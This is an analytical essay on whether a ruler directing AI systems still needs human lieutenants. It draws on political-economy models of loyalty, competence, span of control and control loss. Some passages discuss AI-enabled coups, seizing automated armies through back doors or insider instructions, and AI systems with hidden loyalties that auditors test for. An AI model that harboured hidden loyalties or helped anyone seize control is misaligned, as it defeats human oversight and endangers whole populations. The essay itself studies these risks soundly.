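# Whether a ruler directing AI systems still needs trusted lieutenants

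## Why rulers depend on lieutenants and what AI could change

No one rules alone. A head of state acts through ministers, generals, judges and police chiefs, and the head of an army or a large company relies on deputies. A *lieutenant* is a human delegate to whom a ruler hands real authority, over other people or over AI systems. Lieutenants let one person direct a whole country, but they also limit what that person can do, since they can shirk their duties or deceive or depose the ruler. Writers on AI and politics disagree about whether rulers will still need lieutenants as AI systems take on more of the work of officials and officers.

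Rulers' dependence on lieutenants is an old observation. In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, an essay of the early 1550s, Étienne de La Boétie argued that a tyrant is kept in place by the four or five people who have his ear and share the plunder, not by guards and weapons. Six hundred more profit under them, the six hundred maintain six thousand, and the chain continues until millions have some stake in the regime. Their closeness to the ruler also makes favourites dangerous. La Boétie names Domitian and Commodus among the Roman emperors killed by their own circle. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, David Hume argued that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have only opinion to support them. A Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

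*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes any political system by two numbers. The *selectorate*, of size S, is everyone with an institutional say in who leads. The *winning coalition*, of size W, is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in office. The winning coalition is millions of voters in a mass democracy, but may be a few officers or party bosses in an autocracy. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2011), introducing *The Dictator's Handbook*, recalled people arguing over whether seven or eight individuals mattered in Kim Jong-il's North Korea.

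A small coalition is cheap to satisfy. Suppose a leader has $1,000 to spend, and spending it all on a public good would be worth $20 to each person. With ten essential supporters, the leader can instead give each of them $100, which they prefer. With a hundred, each would get only $10, so they would prefer the public good. Loyalty depends on the ratio of the number of essential supporters (W) to the number of people who could become one (S). In the model, a supporter who defects to a challenger has a W/S chance of a place in the next coalition. If there are ten essential supporters out of a possible ten thousand, that chance is one in a thousand, so they stay. Later statistical work has disputed how well W and S predict what governments do, but the debate about AI requires only the weaker premise that some group of essential supporters exists. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's first rule for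 staying in power is to rely on as few people as possible, and a ruler who follows it has an obvious reason to be interested in AI.

### The minister who knows more than the ruler

Even a ruler with a loyal coalition faces what economists call the *principal-agent problem*, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your aims when you cannot fully observe what they do.

Suppose a ruler tells the agriculture minister to raise the grain harvest by a tenth. The minister gets reports from every province, and the ruler relies on the minister's account of them. Four provinces do well, but two fail, partly because the minister gave the seed contracts to a cousin. The minister reports at length on the four successes and blames the weather for the two failures. The ruler sees a disappointing total but cannot tell whether the weather or the minister is at fault, so the minister keeps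 the job. This can happen even when the minister is not plotting a coup, because the minister has different aims from the ruler and knows more about the provinces.

The formal theory describes the same problem. Two of the six assumptions that *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) attributes to the standard model explain the harvest story. The agent's actions matter to the principal, and the principal has to infer those actions from results. Sacking the minister only partly helps, because the successor will also know more than the ruler. Max Weber, in *Bureaucracy*, compared the political master to a dilettante facing an expert. He thought an absolute monarch was in one respect worse off than a constitutional king, because the absolute monarch gets information only from the officials. When Frederick the Great issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom in Prussia, his officials ignored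 them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

### The case that lieutenants will remain

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) describes a shift from AI that produces text and images to AI that can plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. Such a system, called an *AI agent*, uses tools and pursues a goal over many steps. The argument below is that even a ruler with a million AI agents would still need ministers.

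1. Directing an AI system means specifying what it should do, monitoring what it does and correcting it when it goes wrong.
2. Each of these tasks takes attention and understanding.
3. One person has far too little of either to direct the systems that would run a country.
4. So the ruler gives much of the specifying, monitoring and correcting to other people.
5. Those people come to know things about the systems that the ruler does not know, and can do things to them that the ruler cannot do.
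6. They therefore gain power over the ruler, and the principal-agent problem returns.

Even when a ruler says what he wants, his order leaves a great deal unspecified. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, give the example of software that predicts who threatens the regime. Somebody has to choose the score at which the police act. A low threshold leads the police to arrest harmless people, which breeds resentment, while a high one misses real conspirators. More computing power does not remove the choice, because it depends on which danger the ruler would rather risk. If he leaves it to the head of the secret police, that official decides whom the state arrests.

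Monitoring is difficult for a different reason. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), an earlier version of the article, Kolt expects AI agents to have information that their principals lack, and warns that ordinary supervision may fail against systems that act very fast and in unexpected ways. Records of everything the systems do would help only in part. The United Nations University article *When Everyone Can See Everything, Who Actually Understands Anything?* argues that AI has widened what people can observe in an organisation much more than what they can understand. The kind of work the ruler delegates also matters. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), distinguishes tasks whose results a machine can check, such as a mathematical proof, from open-ended ones that call for either a trusted delegate or expensive human review. Much of government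 is open-ended, since no program can certify that a province is content or that a general is reliable.

A ruler can correct ministers by fining, demoting or frightening them, but it is unclear whether any of these would work on an AI agent. Correcting an agent means rewriting its instructions, retraining it, cutting off its tools or shutting it down. That takes technical skill and the right passwords, and anyone who has both can use them for other purposes. For example, a technician who can fix an error in a policing system could also exempt a friend from it.

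A ruler who spends twelve hours a day supervising a thousand AI agents can give each one 43 seconds of attention. With a million agents, each gets about a twentieth of a second. *Span of control* is the number of subordinates, human or machine, that one person can direct effectively. Tomašev and his co-authors treat the span for AI agents as something researchers still have to establish, and expect it to vary with the task and the agents' reliability. One person can supervise far more agents if each needs a minute of attention a month rather than a minute an hour. So the claim that one person has too little attention is partly empirical, and better AI could make it false.

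### The case that AI can take their place

The opposing argument accepts the same starting point and draws the reverse conclusion.

1. Directing an AI system means specifying, monitoring and correcting.
2. Each of these tasks takes attention and understanding.
3. AI systems can supply both, in whatever quantity the ruler can pay for.
4. So the ruler gives the specifying, monitoring and correcting to other AI systems.
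5. The ruler then has to direct only the system at the top, which one person can manage.
6. No human delegate gains power, and the ruler no longer has a principal-agent problem with people.

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees, but that AI copies of him could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every piece of code and conduct every negotiation. Patel concludes that the firm would have no internal principal-agent problem, because every manager would share one mind. He is only "25% sure" that such firms will work roughly this way.

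In politics, AI that reliably obeys its controller could remove a restraint every dictator so far has faced, the need for loyal people. The online essay *The Alignment Trap* argues that Stalin's suspicion of his subordinates reflected a real difficulty in securing absolute loyalty from people, which a ruler might not face with such AI. Hume's argument would also fail, because it assumes guards who have opinions. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers a ruler who replaces even the loyal supporters of a coup with AI.

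A ruler's need for lieutenants depends heavily on whether AI can oversee AI. *Scalable oversight* methods let a limited or weaker overseer supervise AI systems that are more numerous or more capable. If these methods work well enough, it no longer matters that a ruler has only 43 seconds per agent, because the ruler never looks at most of the agents. If they work badly, adding overseers may create more problems. Tomašev and colleagues warn that in a long chain of delegation, each AI agent may pass a request along without questioning it, so that a small misreading is carried down the whole chain.

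Patel's essay concedes that the principal-agent problem would get worse between a firm's AI managers, who would know nearly everything, and its shareholders, who would know about as little as they do now. A human ruler who hands a country to AI systems is in the position of those shareholders, since the boss in the essay, the AI Sundar, is itself an AI. If he asks the top system whether all is well, he is relying on a subordinate's own account, as he did with the agriculture minister. In Spotmedia's interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari says he thinks dictatorships are far more exposed than democracies to takeover by their own algorithms, because an AI that learned to manipulate an American president would still face Congress, the courts and the state governors.

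Defenders of the opposing argument can reasonably reply that a ruler can test an AI system in ways that would be impossible with a general, for example by putting a thousand copies of it in different simulated crises and seeing which ones rebel. But somebody has to design the simulations and judge the results. A ruler who cannot do this needs either another AI system, which raises the same worry, or an engineer, who would be a lieutenant. The disagreement therefore depends on the fairly narrow question of whether one person, with no expert help from other humans, can have good grounds to trust the AI system that monitors all the others.

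### Many lieutenants, a handful or none

People on both sides tend to conflate three outcomes: a ruler with advanced AI might still need many people, only a handful, or nobody. In La Boétie's figures, AI that did the work of the six thousand and the six hundred would still leave the six. This would be an enormous change for the population, because thousands of officials who might have refused an order would no longer be there. It might have little effect on the ruler's own safety, since the emperors on La Boétie's list had most to fear from people they saw every day.

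Even if every step of the argument for lasting dependence holds, it shows only that rulers will still need some lieutenants, while the evidence against it is often only evidence that they will need fewer. Both can be true, so a company that runs better after dismissing half its managers does not settle the disagreement.

Whether a smaller circle of supporters makes a ruler safer depends on how rare the essential skills are. Suppose AI cuts the ruler's essential supporters (W) from ten to five. If the ruler can still draw replacements from ten thousand people (S), a defector's chance of a place under the next ruler (W/S) falls from one in a thousand to one in two thousand, and loyalty should strengthen. If only twenty people in the country understand the systems well enough to run them, the chance is one in four. Those five can bargain hard, and a rival will want to hire them.

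A ruler can employ lieutenants without needing them. *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) holds that one party's dependence on another rises with how much the first wants what the second controls, and falls with how easily the first can get it elsewhere. The second party's power over the first equals that dependence. A ruler therefore depends on a lieutenant to the extent that the lieutenant's refusal would set the ruler back and the lieutenant would be hard to replace. Both conditions matter. Weber observed that slave economies could not do without slaves, yet the slaves had no power. He also thought monarchs were strong against any single official as long as others were waiting for the post. Bismarck spent years making his ministerial colleagues dependent on him, and was surprised that when he resigned they carried on as though some minor figure had left.

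A ruler can thus employ a hundred thousand clerks without depending on any one of them, yet depend heavily on a single engineer. Clerks who act together can make the ruler depend on them, because a coalition takes away the ruler's alternatives. AI directly affects the availability of alternatives, which is part of Emerson's definition. An AI system that could do a general's job weakens the general even if it never does the job, because the ruler could use it instead. The same system strengthens whoever can switch it off, if few other people can.

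### What kinds of evidence bear on the question

No one has yet run a state with AI in place of lieutenants, so the evidence is indirect and comes from several fields. Economists and political scientists have built formal models that show how much one person can direct, and when a ruler will prefer a loyal but incompetent subordinate to a capable one who could become a rival. These models assume how much attention a subordinate needs, and people disagree about how much an AI would need. Studies of autocracies examine real rulers who could lose their lives, but all the delegates in them are human.

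Experiments can isolate a single task, such as one operator running several drones, a weak AI model checking a stronger one, or an auditor looking for a hidden loyalty. But participants rarely face an opponent with an army or a decision they cannot reverse. Records of how people use AI agents at work, and of how companies have reduced their management, describe behaviour outside the laboratory. However, firms can rely on courts and contracts, and a manager who lets an AI agent write code is not trusting it to protect the manager's life. Governments that already use AI are closer to the case of a ruler directing AI systems, but they are few and often secretive. Scenario analysis can consider systems more capable than any that exist, but it cannot measure how they behave.

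Experimental limits on how many machines one person can supervise may also become outdated, because they apply to the machines tested and later systems may need much less supervision. Findings about rulers' behaviour, such as how a frightened autocrat chooses a defence minister, should last longer.

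## Models of how rulers trade loyalty against competence

The *loyalty-competence tradeoff* is the claim that abler lieutenants serve a ruler better but are also more able, or more tempted, to betray him. An autocrat choosing a defence minister, for example, wants someone who can run an army and who will not turn it on him, but political economists argue that he can seldom have both. Theorists have derived the tradeoff from what the lieutenant knows, where else he could work, and his own wish to rule. These causes should be considered separately because AI could remove one and leave the others.

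### The vizier who can tell when his ruler is weak

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin built the earliest of these models in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin 2026) sets out a simplified version, which runs as follows.

1. The ruler appoints a lieutenant, knowing how competent he is.
2. A challenge arises, such as a plot or a mass protest. With probability θ it is weak and will fail whatever anyone does. Otherwise it is strong, and succeeds only if the lieutenant betrays the ruler.
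3. The lieutenant judges the challenge. He always recognises a strong one, but he recognises a weak one as weak only with probability λ, which measures his competence.
4. The challenger offers him a bribe, and he takes it or stays loyal.
5. If the ruler falls, the lieutenant enjoys the bribe. If the ruler survives, he inflicts a punishment P on a traitor.

A lieutenant who believes a challenge is strong will change sides if the bribe exceeds P(1 − λ)θ/(1 − θ), where P is the punishment for joining a failed challenge, θ is the share of challenges that are weak, and λ is the share of weak challenges he recognises. Suppose half of all challenges are weak and the punishment is worth 10. A lieutenant who cannot tell weak challenges from strong ones (λ = 0) will hold out for more than 10, because half the time he would be joining the losing side. One who recognises nine weak challenges in ten (λ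 = 0.9) will switch for anything above 1. The two are equally honest, but the less competent one is harder to bribe because he does not know when it is safe to leave.

The ruler still has a reason to want a more competent vizier, because a less competent one mistakes riots for revolutions, and the ruler then spends resources suppressing threats that were never serious. He cannot deter betrayal with a contract, because he could not punish the vizier after being deposed, whereas a company can hope that a court will penalise a treacherous executive no matter who ends up running the firm.

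A newer model by Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, lets the ruler decide without any lieutenant. If he does appoint one, the lieutenant reports whether the ruler is vulnerable to an opponent. The ruler then chooses between a safe policy, which is costly, and a risky one, which costs nothing but brings him down if he is in fact vulnerable. So the lieutenant can betray him simply by telling him not to worry. Let q be the chance that the ruler is vulnerable, a the accuracy of the lieutenant's information, w his wage and π the punishment for lying. A lieutenant who sees that the ruler is in danger will hide it if the opponent's reward exceeds

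w + (w + π) × (1 − q)(1 − a) / (qa).

With q at one half, a wage of 1 and a punishment of 4, a lieutenant who is right 60% of the time lies for a reward above 4.33, and one who is right 90% of the time lies for anything above 1.56. A lieutenant who is always right lies for anything above his wage. He lies only when he knows the lie will work, so the threat of punishment doesn't deter him, and the ruler can keep him loyal only by paying him more than the enemy offers.

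The same model explains why rulers in a weak position end up with poor advisers. A higher q lowers the price of every lieutenant, and a ruler with more to lose from falling prefers a less competent one. A ruler who has executed his opponents can expect to be executed if he falls, so repression reduces the immediate danger but worsens the advice he gets later. Egorov and Sonin interpret the 2022 invasion of Ukraine this way. Putin had given as many as seven former bodyguards high posts, and in their account incompetence is enough to explain why his circle failed to warn him, even if nobody was a traitor.

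In this model, the ruler goes without a lieutenant if precautions are so little burden, compared with what he could lose, that he may as well always take them, or if they are too burdensome to be worth taking at all. When the burden is moderate, he values information enough to accept some risk from the lieutenant who supplies it.

In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists called the original a toy model, like the models of the atom in school physics, and more useful for rough understanding than for forecasts. Statistical studies of purges and military appointments have since found this tradeoff between loyalty and competence in real regimes, but the formulas are best read as arguments about the direction of effects.

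### The minister whom the next ruler would hire

Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, reaches a similar result with a model that has no bribes or secret information. In each period the ruler hires a competent or an incompetent subordinate. The subordinate does a job, such as running economic policy, and separately chooses how loyal to be. This loyalty determines the ruler's chance of survival. If the ruler falls, a successor may hire a subordinate who is out of work.

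Able people have less reason to defend the incumbent because they have better prospects under a successor. Suppose a ministry is worth 10 to whoever holds it, and that after a coup an able finance minister has a 60% chance of a new post while a dull one has a 10% chance. The able minister's expected loss from a coup is 4 and the dull one's is 9, so the dull minister has more than twice as much reason to prevent it.

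Zakharov concludes that rulers who care about economic results hire more competent subordinates and lose power sooner. Rulers who give more weight to the future hire incompetent subordinates more often. Long-lived dictatorships therefore need not have better economies, even though a ruler who expects to stay for decades would seem to have good reason to improve the economy.

These two models have different implications for a loyal but mediocre lieutenant who has a good AI assistant. In the vizier model, the skill that makes a lieutenant useful also makes him dangerous. An assistant that helps him tell a riot from a revolution also helps him work out when to change sides. In Zakharov's model, running the economy and defending the ruler are different tasks. An assistant might let a mediocre minister run the treasury well without making him more valuable to the next ruler, who could use the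 same software and give the post to a friend. If AI supplied most of the competence, able ministers would also lose some of their value to a successor, and would have more reason to stay loyal to the incumbent.

### The lieutenant who wants the throne

Real lieutenants can often seize power themselves, without an outside challenger. *A Relational Theory of Autocracy*, which Zhaotian Luo, Spencer Pantoja and Scott Gehlbach presented in January 2026, starts from this possibility. Gehlbach describes the project in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* and lists three departures from the earlier work: the ruler may decline to appoint anyone, the threat comes from the lieutenant, and the game repeats, so a lieutenant who seizes power must then decide whether to trust a lieutenant of his own.

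*Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy*, an earlier abstract by Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo (2025), contrasts a dictator's lieutenant with an employee of a firm. An employee who dislikes the firm can resign, but a dictator may treat resignation as treason and punish it with prison or death, so a coup is often the lieutenant's only viable way out. The possibility of a coup also gives the ruler a reason to keep his promises to the lieutenant, which no court will enforce.

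According to the abstract in the American Economic Association's *Models of Autocracy* (2026), an able lieutenant poses a greater coup threat. He would also be better at preventing coups once in power, so he could expect to rule for longer and has more reason to seize power.

Gehlbach names three kinds of relationship after historical regimes. Under the Idi Amin Principle, the ruler has no stable deputy. Amin had no regular right-hand man in his eight years ruling Uganda, and often served as his own minister of defence. A ruler goes without a deputy when he is too inept to count on winning a power struggle, because he would have to give a deputy more to stay loyal than the deputy's help is worth. Large rents from office have the same effect, because they give a deputy more reason to seize power.

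Most rulers who appoint a deputy follow the Molotov Principle and choose someone neither too able nor too incompetent. Vyacheslav Molotov was useful to Stalin but less able than Trotsky. The Atatürk Principle describes an able ruler with an able deputy, a partnership Gehlbach considers exceptional. Kemal Atatürk relied on İsmet İnönü for most of his fifteen years in power because he was so competent that he had little to fear from a contest. He was also lucky that someone like İnönü was available.

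Amin had no deputy, but he still had soldiers and officials, so his rule is not an example of government without lieutenants. The model leaves these people out. Egorov and Sonin warn in their survey that a game between a dictator and one subordinate resembles a real dictatorship only as much as a principal-agent game resembles a real firm.

The theory suggests that AI could lead a ruler to favour either competence or loyalty in his deputies. If AI made him better at defeating rivals, he would move towards Atatürk's position and could safely appoint able deputies. If AI let the state collect more revenue without a deputy's help, his office would be more valuable to seize, and he would move towards Amin's position and put loyalty first.

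### Watching lieutenants and replacing them

A small calculation can separate two effects that AI might have. It is only an illustration and comes from none of these papers. Let c be the lieutenant's competence, from 0 to 1, and suppose the regime produces 1 + c. The ruler keeps power with probability 1 − kc, where k is the danger that comes with each unit of competence. His expected payoff is therefore

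(1 − kc)(1 + c).

A lieutenant with no competence leaves the ruler with 1, the same as having no lieutenant. For any k below 1, the ruler does best by choosing a lieutenant with competence c = (1 − k)/(2k), or the most competent person available if that exceeds 1.

A machine could also do the job. If its competence is m and r is the risk that the ruler loses power because it breaks down, someone hacks it or someone else takes control of it, the machine yields (1 − r)(1 + m). The last column below shows how low r must be for a machine with m = 0.5 to beat the best human appointment.

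| Danger per unit of competence (k) | Best competence (c) | Chance the ruler loses power | Ruler's payoff | Machine wins if its failure risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.125 | 10% | 1.01 | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 1.125 | 25% |
| 1/3 | 1 | 33% | 1.33 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 20% | 1.6 | never |

Using AI to monitor lieutenants lowers k, because a general of a given ability has less chance of organising a coup unnoticed if software can read officers' messages and track their meetings. The ruler responds by appointing more able people. If k falls from 0.8 to 1/3, he goes from wanting someone with very little ability to wanting the most able candidate he can find.

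As monitoring improves, the ruler's chance of losing power at first rises from 10% to 33%, because he uses the added security to hire more competent and more dangerous people. It falls only once he already employs the most competent people available. The figures depend on the formula, but the mechanism is general, and it fits Zakharov's finding that rulers who want good economic results have shorter careers.

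To replace a lieutenant, AI must do better than the best person the ruler could appoint, not just better than having no lieutenant. A machine with m = 0.5 and a 30% risk of failure yields 1.05, which is enough to displace the lieutenant at k = 0.8 but not at k = 0.5. Rulers who distrust their people most should therefore be the first to replace them. AI that makes people easier to watch gives a ruler a reason to keep them, so better surveillance can delay replacement even while the machines that could replace them improve.

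Better monitoring may lower k more for some officials than for others. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) models a government that adopts standardised, AI-assisted review of its own decisions. Standard rules and logs make open violations easier to detect and reverse, but they also make the review predictable, so insiders can learn what it misses. If able insiders learn fastest, the review protects the ruler less against them than against mediocre officials, who posed little threat anyway.

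That model also includes a successor who inherits the system and may be an autocrat. Combined with the relational theory, this suggests a danger the calculation leaves out. A system that watches every officer is very valuable to whoever seizes it, and a usurper who expects it to protect him from later coups has more reason to attempt his own.

### When the lieutenant directs machines

So far the AI has belonged to the ruler. Now suppose a lieutenant runs it, as head of an automated police force or of the team that maintains the ruler's AI systems. The ruler still has to trade loyalty against competence, but two of the conditions behind that choice change.

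One assumption in these models is that the ruler can judge competence. Egorov and Sonin let him appoint a lieutenant of whatever accuracy he likes, and the Molotov Principle requires him to find someone of middling competence. A ruler can judge a general to some extent from past campaigns. He is much less able to tell whether the person running his AI systems is a plodding administrator or someone who could install a back door that nobody else would find.

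In the calculation above, such ignorance can eliminate the whole benefit of having a lieutenant. At k = 0.5 the ruler wants a lieutenant with c = 0.5, who is worth 1.125 to him. Suppose he cannot tell the candidates apart, and half are useless (c = 0) and half brilliant (c = 1). A useless lieutenant is worth 1 to him, and so is a brilliant one, who doubles output but topples him half the time. At k = 0.8 the brilliant candidate is worth only 0.4, the average is 0.7, and the ruler would do better to appoint nobody. Amin's solution is therefore more attractive to a ruler who cannot assess technical skill, provided that he can do without it.

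The other condition is that a traitor must bring people with him. A general planning a coup has to persuade colonels, who have to persuade soldiers, and any of them may refuse or inform on him. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that security forces act as a check on the state because they can refuse orders, overthrow a government or stand aside while others do, and that automation weakens this check. Soldiers' ability to refuse orders also protects a ruler from his own generals. If ten thousand armed drones obey one commander, he can defect with all of them.

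*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that someone could seize an automated army by taking over the AI systems that control it, through political subversion, back doors, cyber-attack or instructions inserted by insiders. The attacker might work for the company that built the army. In the calculation, concentrating force this way raises k. If monitoring had lowered k from 0.8 to 0.5 and the new command structure pushed it back to 0.8, the ruler would again want someone close to a nonentity.

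But a less competent lieutenant may make poor use of the AI systems. Suppose that each unit of competence is worth four times as much when the lieutenant directs AI, so the payoff becomes (1 − kc)(1 + 4c). Even at k = 0.8, the best choice of c rises from 0.125 to 0.5, and the ruler accepts a 40% chance of losing power instead of 10%. A ruler may therefore appoint an able lieutenant he fears if that lieutenant's work with AI is valuable enough.

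A ruler has other options besides choosing a less competent lieutenant. Egorov and Sonin mention a 2015 model by McMahon and Slantchev in which the ruler appoints the most competent general and keeps him in check by underfunding him. A ruler could similarly limit how many machines each lieutenant commands, though a commander with too few would fight badly. The ruler could also require two people to approve any large order, but those two could conspire to remove the ruler.

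Giving a lieutenant too little power is also risky. Without independent strength, he has no reason to believe the ruler's promises and may prefer to act before the ruler discards him. In the same American Economic Association session as the relational theory, Jack Paine presented a model of deals between a ruler and the opposition. In it, sharing power helps the opposition defend what the ruler has promised, but also equips it to attack him. The same reasoning applies to a lieutenant, because the passwords that assure him the ruler can't simply dismiss him are also the ones he would need for a coup.

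### Subordinates without ambitions

Each of these models relies on a motive that an AI subordinate with no outside options and no ambitions would lack. The bribe in the vizier model would have no effect, because it would have no value to the system. The job market in Zakharov's model would not influence the system either, since it would have no career to pursue under a successor. The relational theory centers on an agent who wants to be the principal, and a system without ambitions would not have that desire.

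If AI systems were honest, a ruler would choose the most accurate one he could get. In the newer model by Egorov and Sonin, a ruler can lose power because his lieutenant recognises a danger and hides it, or because the lieutenant fails to see it. With an honest adviser, only the second risk remains. It equals q(1 − a), where q is the probability that the ruler is vulnerable and a is the adviser's accuracy. If the ruler is vulnerable half the time, an honest adviser who is right 60% of the time leaves him with a 20% chance of losing power, and one who is right 99% of the time leaves him with a 0.5% chance.

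But the ruler's usual means of control would disappear along with the motives for treason. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI agents lack the psychology that lets a state motivate people or make them suffer for disobedience, and that a machine's apparent loyalty would not be loyalty in the human sense. A lieutenant in Zakharov's model defends the ruler because he has a post to lose. An AI system with nothing to lose defends the ruler only if it is designed to, and it may serve a usurper who obtains the passwords just as well.

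Even on this generous assumption, the people who train, repair and give access to the system still have careers, fears and ambitions, so the models still apply to them. The ruler also still fears being executed, which may lead him to prefer technicians who are too limited to threaten him and so end up with worse machines. Errors can still happen without any disloyalty, and a ruler who cannot judge his AI system's accuracy may follow it into a disaster as readily as he would follow an incompetent minister.

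This assumption may be false. Some systems might have aims of their own, or a *hidden loyalty*, which is a disposition to secretly serve someone other than the apparent principal. Experimenters have begun to test whether auditors can detect hidden loyalties. If more competent systems were also better at concealing their aims or loyalties, the risk r would rise with competence m. If r rose in proportion to m, the machine's payoff would take the same form as the human lieutenant's, with its own value of k. A ruler who could choose the competence of either would then pick whichever had the lower k. He can judge the risk from generals using the long history of coups, but for machines he would have to rely on tests and on whoever designed them.

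## Models of how much one person can direct

The models of loyalty and competence mostly give the ruler a single deputy and do not address how many he needs. Older research on armies, factories and offices uses the limits of one person's attention to work out how many supervisors a large organisation must have. The argument that lieutenants will remain relies on such a limit.

### Counting relationships

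Early management writers relied on experience to set limits on how many subordinates one person can direct. Sir Ian Hamilton, a British general, wrote in 1921 that a person can handle three to six, with groups of three near the top of an organisation and groups of six near the bottom. He described a politician in charge of munitions who gave seventeen subordinates direct access to him and nearly died of overwork.

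V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant, tried to derive a limit. In his chapter of *Papers on the Science of Administration* (Gulick, Urwick and colleagues, 1937), he argued that supervisors underestimate their burden because they count only the people who report to them. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, he deals with each man alone and with the two as a pair, and each behaves differently when the other is there. Tom also has to keep in mind what Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick. For n subordinates, Graicunas counted:

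- n direct relationships between the supervisor and each subordinate
- n(n − 1) cross relationships, one for each subordinate's view of each other subordinate
- n(2ⁿ/2 − 1) group relationships, counting every group once for each of its members.

The total number of relationships is n(2ⁿ/2 + n − 1), where n is the number of subordinates. Tom's two subordinates give him 6 relationships, four would give him 44, five would give him 100, and twelve would give him 24,708. Adding a fifth subordinate increases the staff by a quarter but more than doubles the number of relationships. Graicunas concluded that a person should supervise at most five people, and most probably only four.

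That conclusion depends on the further assumption that a supervisor can watch at most 12 cross and 28 group relationships. Four subordinates produce exactly those numbers, so Graicunas in effect assumed the limit he wanted to derive. His formula also counts every possible relationship, including those that take up none of the supervisor's time. He exempted routine work, in which subordinates have little to do with one another. In the First World War, the commander of a British infantry division could manage six subordinates because three of them led similar brigades that had no regular dealings with each other.

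Much of what AI agents do may fall under this exemption. A million agents that each check one tax return have none of Graicunas's cross relationships, but they have nearly a trillion if they negotiate with each other and pass work around. These relationships also matter more to a ruler than to a factory manager, because what two generals think of each other affects whether they will plot together.

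Herbert Simon thought the search for a correct number was misguided. *The Proverbs of Administration* (Simon, 1946) compared the rules of management to proverbs, which tend to come in contradictory pairs. One rule was to keep spans of control narrow and another was to keep the number of levels low, but an organisation of a given size cannot do both, because narrow spans add levels. Simon imagined a small health department in which eleven employees report to one health officer. An adviser who believes in narrow spans would appoint a chief inspector and a head nurse to relieve the officer, while one who believes in few levels would abolish the same two posts because they slow everything down. Simon complained that supporters of narrow spans had proposed limits of three, five and even eleven without explaining how they reached them.

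A ruler faces the same choice. With wider spans of control, he has fewer officials between himself and the people who carry out his orders, but he knows each minister less well and watches each one less closely.

In *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* (1979), the economists Keren and Levhari looked for the hierarchy that minimises the combined cost of wages and slow decisions. They found that supervisors near the top should have fewer direct subordinates than those lower down, as Hamilton had advised. The difference shrinks as wages matter less, and disappears if only speed matters. If AI supervisors cost very little, wages would hardly matter, and a ruler could have the lowest ranks supervised as closely as his ministers.

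### What happens to an order on the way down

In a 1967 article on the size of firms, Oliver Williamson quantified how extra levels of hierarchy add to *control loss*, the share of a leader's intention that is lost or distorted as orders and reports pass through those levels. He took the idea partly from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who asked people to redraw a picture of an owl, each copying the previous person's drawing, and found that the eighteenth copy was recognisably a cat.

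Williamson's model, which van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, restate, has one central formula. If a subordinate carries out a fraction a of a superior's intentions, and the organisation has n levels including the top, then the fraction that survives to the bottom is

A = aⁿ⁻¹.

Some of what a ruler intends is lost even if every official is loyal, because people misunderstand instructions and summarise reports. More is lost when officials have aims of their own.

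Suppose a ruler has a million subordinates at the bottom of the hierarchy, and 90% of his intention survives each layer below him.

| Span of control | Layers below the ruler | Intermediaries | Intention that survives | Share each layer must preserve to match a span of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 111,110 | 53% | 90% |
| 100 | 3 | 10,100 | 73% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 81% | 73% |

With wider spans, the ruler needs far fewer intermediaries and more of his intention survives. But the share each layer preserves is unlikely to stay at 90% as spans widen, because a supervisor with a thousand subordinates can give each of them only a hundredth of the time that a supervisor with ten can. The last column shows how far that share can fall before widening the span leaves the ruler worse off. At a span of 1,000, he still does better than at a span of 10 as long as each layer preserves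 more than 73% of what it receives.

AI could also reduce control loss without widening spans. If each layer preserved 99% of the ruler's intention, a hierarchy with a span of 10 and 111,110 AI supervisors would keep 94% of it through all six layers. Bartlett's subjects had only the last person's drawing to copy, whereas an AI supervisor can pass on the ruler's exact words along with its own instructions. It still has to turn a general order into specific ones, and can misread the order in the process.

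Williamson's formula treats lost intention as wasted work, which suits a firm. A firm that keeps 53% of its owner's intention across a million workers still gets as much useful work as it would from 531,000 perfectly obedient ones, and it stops growing only when another layer costs more than it brings in. For a ruler, it matters what the other 47% consists of, because it may be harmless confusion or it may include a general building a private army.

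Reports also lose accuracy on the way up. The economist Kenneth Boulding warned in a 1966 lecture that the leaders of large, authoritarian organisations are especially likely to live "in purely imaginary worlds". Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn conjecture that every hierarchy eventually reaches a point where the person in charge can no longer correct it because he lacks the information to find out what is wrong. They support this with a computer simulation, which is weak evidence about how soon a real government would reach that point.

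### Checks and incentives

Loss of control need not limit the size of an organisation if supervision is good enough. Calvo and Wellisz (1978) argued in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* that loss of control may limit a firm's size if employees know when someone is checking on them, but that the height of the hierarchy places no limit on the firm's size if they do not know.

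Suppose a clerk gains 10 from each day of idleness, and his supervisor checks on him one day in twenty. If the clerk cannot predict the day, he will work every day as long as the penalty for being caught idle is above 200. If he can predict it, he will work only on that day. The supervisor's superior can check on the supervisor just as unpredictably, so each new layer can work as hard as the one above it.

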